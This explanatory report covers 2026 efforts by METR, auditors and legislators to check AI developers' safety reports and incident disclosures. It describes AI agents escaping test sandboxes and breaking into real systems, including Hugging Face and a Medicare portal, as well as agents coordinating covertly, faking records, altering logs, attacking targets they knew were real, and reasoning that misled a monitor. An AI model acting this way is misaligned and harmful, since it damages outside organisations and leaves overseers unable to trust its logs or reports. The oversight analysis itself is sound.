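METR had much better access for its next assessment, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause.

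Its staff disagreed about some of this. Well-specified tasks are those that software can grade automatically, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was.

The finding mattered because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agreed that the July 15 models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought the August report understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the assessment, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed by the time the assessment was published.

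On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore leaves open whether the August report was wrong about July. METR could not settle the question either, despite its unusual access, and had said only that an earlier crossing was plausible.

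Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same August report in which it assessed its models. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as researchers learn more, but a new definition can change the result, as it would have for NASA's cracked turbine blades. A reader comparing two reports therefore needs to know which version of the threshold each one used.

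### Who chose the evidence and who could cut it

In the pilot, Anthropic wrote the checklist answers and chose most of the documents METR saw. Anthropic also issued an open call for volunteers to be interviewed, although METR could contact other employees privately. METR could ask for more information, and the correction about training pressure shows that asking was useful. But a reviewer can follow up only on problems it has reason to suspect. In autumn 2026, METR had long access to internal data, which gave it a better chance of finding things nobody at Anthropic had thought to mention.

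Companies also had a say in what METR published. The terms could be restrictive, as they were in METR's joint review with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Each group sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026, to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. The researchers worked on OpenAI's computers at its premises, where they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary.

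| Review | What the company could do | What readers learned about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Check the review before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | METR could not independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
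| Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted some of the most important findings |

Readers can allow for missing information if they know a company has removed it. In the pilot, METR also assessed the redactions in Anthropic's report. It found them small, clearly marked and reasonable, and said that only those about computing power and the differences between models mattered to its conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic summarised what that redacted evidence was about.

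The November redactions did more damage because they hid findings that METR said had informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said that publishing the material could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason for secrecy when the worry is that AI development is already too fast. But without the findings, readers could not test METR's reasoning as METR had tested Anthropic's, and had to trust METR instead.

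### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, its people were too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

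METR itself had disclosed some of the evidence, writing that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted people from AI laboratories. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

METR's published principles address part of this criticism. Under them, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers in the November review and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Chan and Huamani reported that METR also takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, so it avoids the arrangement that corrupted Gujarat's factory audits. But the companies it evaluates do give it access to their models and free use of them, for its research as well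 as its evaluations, so METR has something to lose if a company stops cooperating.

METR's record suggests that this has not made it especially lenient. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and it published its finding about acceleration when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic tolerated that criticism, so the record cannot show what METR would do if a company threatened to withdraw access, or whether a less tolerant company would have given it access in the first place.

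Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the researchers' wider access at Anthropic but doubted that six people could audit a frontier laboratory, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that they would inevitably leave some areas unexamined, because they would face as many documents as the employees did while also designing their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, because companies rarely volunteer for such scrutiny. These views are compatible, since a small team can find serious problems, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in three weeks, without being able to certify that no others exist.

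The comparison with bank supervisors fails because METR has less power. A supervisor can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot dismiss it, whereas METR can only publish, within whatever limits it has agreed with the company.

### What insiders have said

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 major launches and the drafting of its current framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

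He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

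As lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, Robinson was unusually well placed to judge the reports. In the widely quoted parts of his essay, his complaint resembles that of the trainers in Afghanistan, whose warnings reached people who carried on regardless. Those parts do not accuse OpenAI of falsifying a report, and thezvi thought the Astra system card was alarming to anyone who read it closely. An accurate safety report can still give misleading reassurance if readers assume that the company has dealt with the problems it describes.

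He also questioned how much any such report could establish. In an interview, he called alignment, the task of making models behave as their developers intend, a science problem rather than an engineering one, saying "we don't know how." If he is right, more staff and longer reports would not by themselves justify a confident conclusion.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reported his statement that OpenAI was also strengthening security in its research environments, improving its monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. His first claim had recent support, since OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after the model did poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. That decision does not address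 Robinson's criticism of the wider culture, and Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. He was one of several people to leave. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team the month before, saying he wanted to work from outside to make sure the public was informed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026). People who resign over safety are not a random sample of employees, and those who think the reports are fair have less reason to publish essays about them.

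Staff who stay may also find it risky to share what they know. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny noted that no one had reported a connection to Robinson's resignation. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the three had mishandled secrets, tried to expose a danger, or both.

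Changes inside a company can also affect who reports bad news and who receives it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety. Moving assessors into the teams whose work they assess could make them better informed or less independent, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened from an organisation chart.

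### Why the most open company can look worst

Most of the published criticism of risk reports concerns Anthropic, partly because Anthropic has published so much. If two companies each had 20 serious weaknesses, reviewers might find ten at the more open company and only two at the other, and the public would know only about those. Even thezvi, whose commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* is highly critical of the August document, credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld.

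OpenAI has allowed outside testing for years. It told the OECD that it reported the findings of assessors such as METR in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). OpenAI therefore decides which findings are relevant, whereas METR itself publishes its reviews of Anthropic. The 2026 pilot at OpenAI went deeper, and the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Both expected later reviews to be more transparent.

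Google and Meta have had less public review of this kind. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 on the danger that AI agents used inside a company might operate outside its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a fairer basis for comparison than the Anthropic reviews, because METR asked all four companies the same question over the same month. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

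Google's and Meta's risk reports do not seem to have received a series of independent reviews comparable to METR's work on Anthropic. Because outsiders have checked these reports less often, a short list of published faults at either company does not show whether its reports are better or worse supported than Anthropic's.

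## What did legislatures learn when they questioned AI developers about the 2026 security incidents?

In the second half of 2026, legislators started asking OpenAI and Anthropic how AI models had got into other organisations' computer systems during training and testing. Anthropic had invited METR to study its internal data, but the legislators had no such invitation.

The first discovery was made by a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. It reported its breach on July 16, before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI then searched its records of earlier training and testing and found more incidents, including a break-in at a website of Medicare,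 Australia's national health insurance system.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test that should have had no internet access. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Hugging Face had also missed its intruder, legislators might not have known there were any incidents to ask about.

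### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then found a way into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

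| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
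| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| October 6 | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| November 23 | The government tables the emails and messages in parliament | 157 |

Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, dates the breach to June 18. Both that date and June 19 are correct, because the breach occurred late in the morning of June 18 in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and early in the morning of June 19 in eastern Australia. The company sent its email on September 9, San Francisco time, but Pearlman gives the Australian date. The one-day difference matters little in an 83-day delay, but it could determine whether a company had met a 24-hour reporting deadline.

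OpenAI sent the email to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said an OpenAI model had used it to read parts of the server's internal files and create a small test file. It also said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. The value of that reassurance depended on how thorough the review was, which Services Australia could judge only by examining its own records or accepting OpenAI's offer of a briefing and supporting evidence.

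### What the hearing and the documents added

Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on October 6, less than two weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age reported that he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

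Kwon's reason for the delay is plausible, since OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs and an early warning might have been wrong. But the company had a written record of the incident for at least 29 days before it told anyone at Services Australia. In that time somebody else could have found and used the same flaw, and the agency did not need to know why the agent had behaved as it did to fix it. Wanting more facts also does not explain why OpenAI reported a break-in at a national health system through a public inbox. Kwon acknowledged that the company should have used all the right channels.

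His agreement that the breach might have gone unnoticed was probably the hearing's most useful result. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his answer does not establish whether Services Australia's own monitoring would eventually have caught the breach. But the agency had not raised an alarm in 83 days, and the Australian government knew about the breach because the company responsible had chosen to report it. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a law making such reports compulsory.

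Legislators also learned at the hearing that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025. Kwon said the company had found no further incidents involving Australian websites but would adjust its approach if it did, which made clear that the search was unfinished.

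Seven weeks later, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released the documents at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They revealed delays within the government that OpenAI's testimony could not have revealed. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email was sent. In the meantime, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

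OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the nine days show that an organisation that receives a warning can also be slow to pass it on internally. The papers came from the government's files, so parliament could read them without OpenAI's permission but could not learn from them what OpenAI's staff had said to one another between August 12 and September 10.

### Casar's letters

In the United States, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led two letters to the companies on August 10. The letter to Altman had 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions, many of them in several parts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The letter to Dario Amodei of Anthropic had 22 signatures and 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The signers asked both companies to release their logs of what the models had done and to answer by August 24.

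Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31. Casar wrote back to both on September 2, calling their replies insufficient and setting a new deadline of September 15. He listed the questions that he thought they had not answered, or not answered fully:

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Other incidents | How often its models had reached the internet without permission | What the runs it reviewed covered, and whether it had found every incident |
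| Models in use inside the company | How often they had exceeded their limits in the past year, and whom it had told | The same, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach |
| Monitoring and warnings | Reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests | Whether anyone had warned of the risk or noticed odd activity |
| The models' instructions | The task and the scoring incentives | The task and the models' written reasoning |
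| Consequences | What became of the passwords and data the models took | How a model tried to get money, and how close it came |
| Telling the authorities | Whether it had told law enforcement or any agency | Its rules for alerting its leaders, victims and governments |

He also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework and whether the required safeguards had been in place. He wrote that neither company had committed to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence. No honest company could give such a guarantee, so its absence is less revealing than a failure to say how many times a model had escaped.

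The replies and the technical reports published that August contained new facts, which Casar (2026) summarised in his second letter to OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some faked records or tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. Agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued.

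An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody told senior staff how significant it was. As with the space shuttle's O-rings, some people saw part of the problem well before those in charge understood it.

### What a letter can compel

A company can legally ignore a letter from individual members of Congress, and the members cannot make its staff testify under oath. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees, and the signatories were all Democrats, then the minority party in the House. The federal law against lying to Congress would probably not have covered the replies, because it applies to investigations that a committee or another official body has authorised.

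The members wanted more than letters, so they called for hearings. In a separate letter, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar published, they asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold them. In August, Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reported that a bill to require independent security audits had not advanced and that the Trump administration had said very little publicly about the incidents.

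Letters have one advantage over reading a company's published report. If a legislator asks in writing how often models have escaped and the company doesn't give a number, the company knows it left the number out, and everyone else can see that it did. The omission may still be innocent. OpenAI was two months into reviewing an enormous quantity of records at the time of the Australian hearing, so it may not have known the number in August.

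### Why Casar wanted the logs

In its reply, Anthropic assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents." Casar (2026) answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. An outsider would need a record of what each model did to run the safeguards on it and see whether they would have blocked the model before any harm occurred.

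Anthropic published some test results a week later. According to these, the filters on a public model called Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. Safeguards that block dangerous actions in products such as Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. New monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the software to treat the incident as if nothing real was at stake.

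These results support the assurance for one set of safeguards but qualify it for another, a distinction the single sentence in the reply did not make. The results came from Anthropic's own tests, but the company also published the log of the most serious incident, so outsiders could begin to check at least that part of its analysis.

Casar's argument is a good reason to let someone outside the company see the logs, but not necessarily to make them public. Anthropic said it was withholding most of them to protect the organisations its models had attacked. A committee or an independent reviewer could examine them in confidence, as inquiries do with secret documents.

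The value of a confidential review depends on its terms, and Casar objected to the terms at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research had six days of supervised access and could not see everything the models had written. They could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, so they could not study the message boards that agents had begun using in May. They also warned that their AI-assisted analysis might contain errors. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms with METR for an investigation of its own incidents. These provided for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from other periods and to employees who were free to share confidential information.

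### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

The cause of Anthropic's incidents matters to a legislature because different causes call for different remedies. If the models attacked real companies only because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet, better test environments would largely solve the problem. If the models were also too willing to cause harm, it could recur wherever they are used. Anthropic's public explanation changed over six weeks:

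| | July 30 | August 31 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | An operational failure and two alignment failures | The same two alignment failures, in more serious forms than it had reported before |
| Did the models think they were in a simulation? | Yes, mostly, and "arguably reasonably" | Not yet clear | Earlier claims about their beliefs had been too strong |
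| Incidents disclosed | Three | Three | Four |

In its July report, Anthropic concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation, mainly because they often wrote this in their reasoning. But the same report contained evidence against this. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. It had first reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then talked itself out of the idea.

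In their August 10 letter, the members of Congress questioned whether Anthropic could infer what Claude believed from what it said. They noted that Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested the models' stated beliefs in any other way. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified the two alignment failures as motivated reasoning and recklessness. On September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

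By then the company's researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had been somewhat encouraged by an unreleased research model that stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. But that model kept attacking in most of the reruns, which suggested that it had stopped the first time by luck.

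Anthropic had been discussing an outside review before the members wrote, so their letter may not have prompted the new analysis. But the members had identified the weakest step in the company's argument using only public documents.

### The sentence in Anthropic's letter to Congress

Anthropic wrote in a letter to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this sentence in a list of criticisms of Anthropic and said the company had later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the list and Amodei's response. By thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that the letter was among several things Anthropic "could have handled better" and took responsibility.

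The sentence is partly defensible. On September 9 Anthropic still said that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and that it had found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But misalignment also includes the use of unintended means, which Anthropic did find. A legislator who read that there was no evidence of "misaligned goals" could easily have concluded that there was no evidence of misalignment. The first half of the sentence is harder to defend, because by August 31 Anthropic was describing the misconfiguration as only part of the explanation.

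The seriousness of the discrepancy depends partly on when Anthropic wrote the letter, which thezvi does not date. Casar quoted Anthropic's August 24 reply several times on September 2 but did not quote this sentence, so it may come from that reply or a later one. On August 24, the sentence would have matched the company's published position, although Anthropic was already running experiments to test that position and could have said the question was open. After August 31, the sentence would have contradicted the company's published analysis.

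The sentence could have got into the letter in several ways. The letter's writers may have relied on the July report without knowing that researchers had changed their minds. Someone may have shortened a careful statement about the models pursuing no goals of their own until it implied too much. Or someone may have preferred the more comfortable explanation because the members were calling for federal limits on AI and an investigation into Anthropic's culpability. Anthropic published less comfortable findings on its own website, which is evidence against a plan to conceal them but does not show what the letter's writers intended.

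Only the drafts and dated internal messages could settle this, and members of Congress could not obtain them with a letter.

Anthropic corrected the underlying claim in its own publications within six weeks. The September 9 analysis quotes the July description of the incidents as closer to operational failures, explains that this description relied on the models' written reasoning, and replaces it. The correction was clear and specific, but a legislator who had read only the letter would not have learned of it unless Anthropic wrote again or somebody pointed out the new analysis.

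Whatever the explanation, the sentence fits the definition of misleading reassurance reasonably well. Anthropic's July report had already described models that recognised real targets and kept attacking them, so evidence for a less comforting account was available to those who wrote the letter, even if they had not read it.

### Why the first review missed an incident

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, which occurred outside those runs. The company had tried to include every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents to find those runs, and they overlooked one set. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR.

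The large number of runs, 141,006, made the review sound more complete than it was. A review can examine every run it includes without a mistake and still miss problems in the runs it leaves out. The VA's official waiting list in Phoenix misled readers in the same way. How the runs were chosen matters more than how many there were, and Casar asked about that choice when he asked which periods, models and types of test they covered.

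The missed incident happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest one in the July report. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, making the test impossible. It tried eight times to abandon the task but could not. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than the others, partly because the model had tried to stop.

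The August 10 letter asked Anthropic on what basis it could assure Congress that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. Casar's follow-up listed this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered, and a week later the company disclosed the fourth incident. Anthropic says only that it discovered the overlooked transcripts in August, so it may or may not have known about them when it replied on August 24.

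After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The new search is much better evidence than the July review, mainly because it did not depend on guessing which tests had internet access. It found the four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence of its reliability, because a search with an 80% chance of catching each serious incident would still catch all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The second stage also relied on an AI model's judgement, and Anthropic had just found that a model's reasoning could mislead an AI monitor.

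At the Australian hearing on October 6, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems, had found none, and would report any such activity within days or sooner. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that one model had sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

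Orr's testimony concerned Australia, so the new incidents do not contradict it. They also do not contradict the September claim that a search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, because Anthropic considered them less severe and said they had minimal impact. But a legislator who read that claim in September could not have known what Anthropic was counting as less serious. The White House described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and said Anthropic had discovered them in late September and told officials on October 9. The company had also notified each agency involved, possibly earlier.

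## Which of these methods can work on AI developers' safety reports?

Most of what legislators learned about the 2026 incidents came from the companies' searches of their own records. The methods that worked on armies, hospitals and carmakers used evidence that the report's author did not control, such as a car on a public road or a drawer of printouts that an auditor could open. Much of the comparable evidence about a frontier developer is available only if the company agrees.

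| Method | What it needs | What exists for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | The model the company assessed, and tests it has not prepared for | Anyone can test public models, but testing internal ones usually requires consent |
| Inspection of records | A right to open files that the company did not select | Voluntary reviews, and EU powers that officials have hardly used |
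| Compelled testimony | Legal power, and questioners who know what to ask | Subpoenas, seldom combined with technical expertise |
| Protected insiders | Somebody safe to tell, and a reason to tell them | Job protection for some employees, but no reward |
| Public access to documents | A law that covers the author's files | Access to some government copies |

### Measurement and records

Outsiders can test a public model without the developer's help by using it as a customer would. A tester might split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, spread them over several accounts and see whether the company notices. This is the nearest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. It works only if the company does not know who the tester is, and it may break the company's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends legal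 protection for researchers who do such work in good faith.

Tests of public products reveal little about the models a company uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased prototype, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the safeguards usually applied to public products. An auditor can correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

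Reviewers need records to examine internal systems, and so far they have mostly had to ask for them. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published by Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee described the process behind METR's 2026 comparison of four developers. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without having the blueprints.

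That method can confirm a suspicion but is poor at finding a problem nobody suspects. For example, a questionnaire about the official waiting list in Phoenix would not have uncovered the printouts in the drawer.

Companies have reason to limit access because their records contain trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, and attackers could reach those records through a reviewer's computers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that hides each side's material from the other during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

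These precautions answer the objection to letting reviewers see secrets, but readers still cannot see those secrets. After Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, one sceptic of its implications complained that it "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. Readers would then have to trust that body too, rather than only a reviewer whose access depends on the company.

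### Testimony, insiders and public documents

Legislators can compel testimony from an AI executive as easily as from any other. In September 2026 Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions. In one, he asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would answer fully, given its earlier delays. But Hawley's party controlled the Senate, so he had a better chance of getting a subpoena than the House Democrats who had written in August.

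Sworn testimony is best at establishing what people knew. It is much less useful when nobody at the company knows whether the model is safe, because questioning witnesses cannot produce the missing evidence.

Insiders can point reviewers to the right records. California's SB 53 lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them, although private parties cannot sue over other breaches of the law (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But SB 53 does not protect employees who report a danger to METR or another private evaluator.

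The omission may already matter. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their phones for such messages, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI, which had cited its rules on sensitive information, disputed his account. Whoever is right, evaluators inside a company will learn less if employees think that talking to them could end their careers. A legislature could partly fix this by adding approved auditors to the list of people employees may safely tell.

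Freedom of information laws generally cover government bodies, so a journalist cannot use them to request a private developer's emails. Australia's Medicare papers likewise came only from the government. A journalist may be able to request what a developer sends to a government, but California has exempted the confidential summaries it receives.

Redacted parts of safety documents could be published after a delay, since many commercial secrets lose value as newer models replace old ones. SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted safety documents for five years. A legislature could order their release at the end of that time, except for details that would still help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Publication would come too late to affect decisions about the model, but developers would know that readers would eventually compare the redacted version with the fuller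 one.

### What a clean assessment is worth

An assessor who examines a model and finds nothing wrong gives readers some reason to worry less. How much less depends on how often the assessor would have caught a problem that was there. Say the chance of a serious problem is 10% beforehand, and the assessor never raises a false alarm. If the assessment catches 80% of serious problems, the chance that one remains after a clean result is about 2%:

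0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If it catches only 30%, the chance is about 7%:

0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07

A company would describe both assessments the same way in a risk report, by writing that the assessor found no serious problem. Alexa Pan argued in July 2026 that alignment assessments have not been proven reliable. In this example, that means nobody knows whether the right number is 80%, 30% or something else. If a company reports the clean result without stating this uncertainty, readers can assume the better figure.

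The true detection rate may be low. Many tests score a model's answers to fixed questions, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of the model alone cannot establish how it will behave in use. The rate may also be falling. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee that the tools for detecting misaligned models were getting worse (*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026). If detection fell from 80% to 30% from one model to the next, the models might both pass, and the company could truthfully report clean results for both even though the remaining risk had more than tripled.

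Repeating an assessment helps only if the second one can catch what the first one missed. Suppose the risk of a problem is 10% and each assessment catches 30% of problems. One clean result would reduce the risk to about 7%, and a second, independent one would reduce it to about 5%. If both assessments miss the same problems because the model recognises that it is being tested, the second clean result would leave the risk at about 7%.

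Assessors could estimate what share of problems they catch by having engineers plant some. The engineers would train some models to misbehave secretly, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the assessors identified. If the assessors caught eight out of ten, the estimate would be 80%, but with so few models the true rate could be between about 44% and 97%. Planted problems may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Even so, assessors would have a measured rate to use instead of a guess. METR has tested monitoring in a similar way. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

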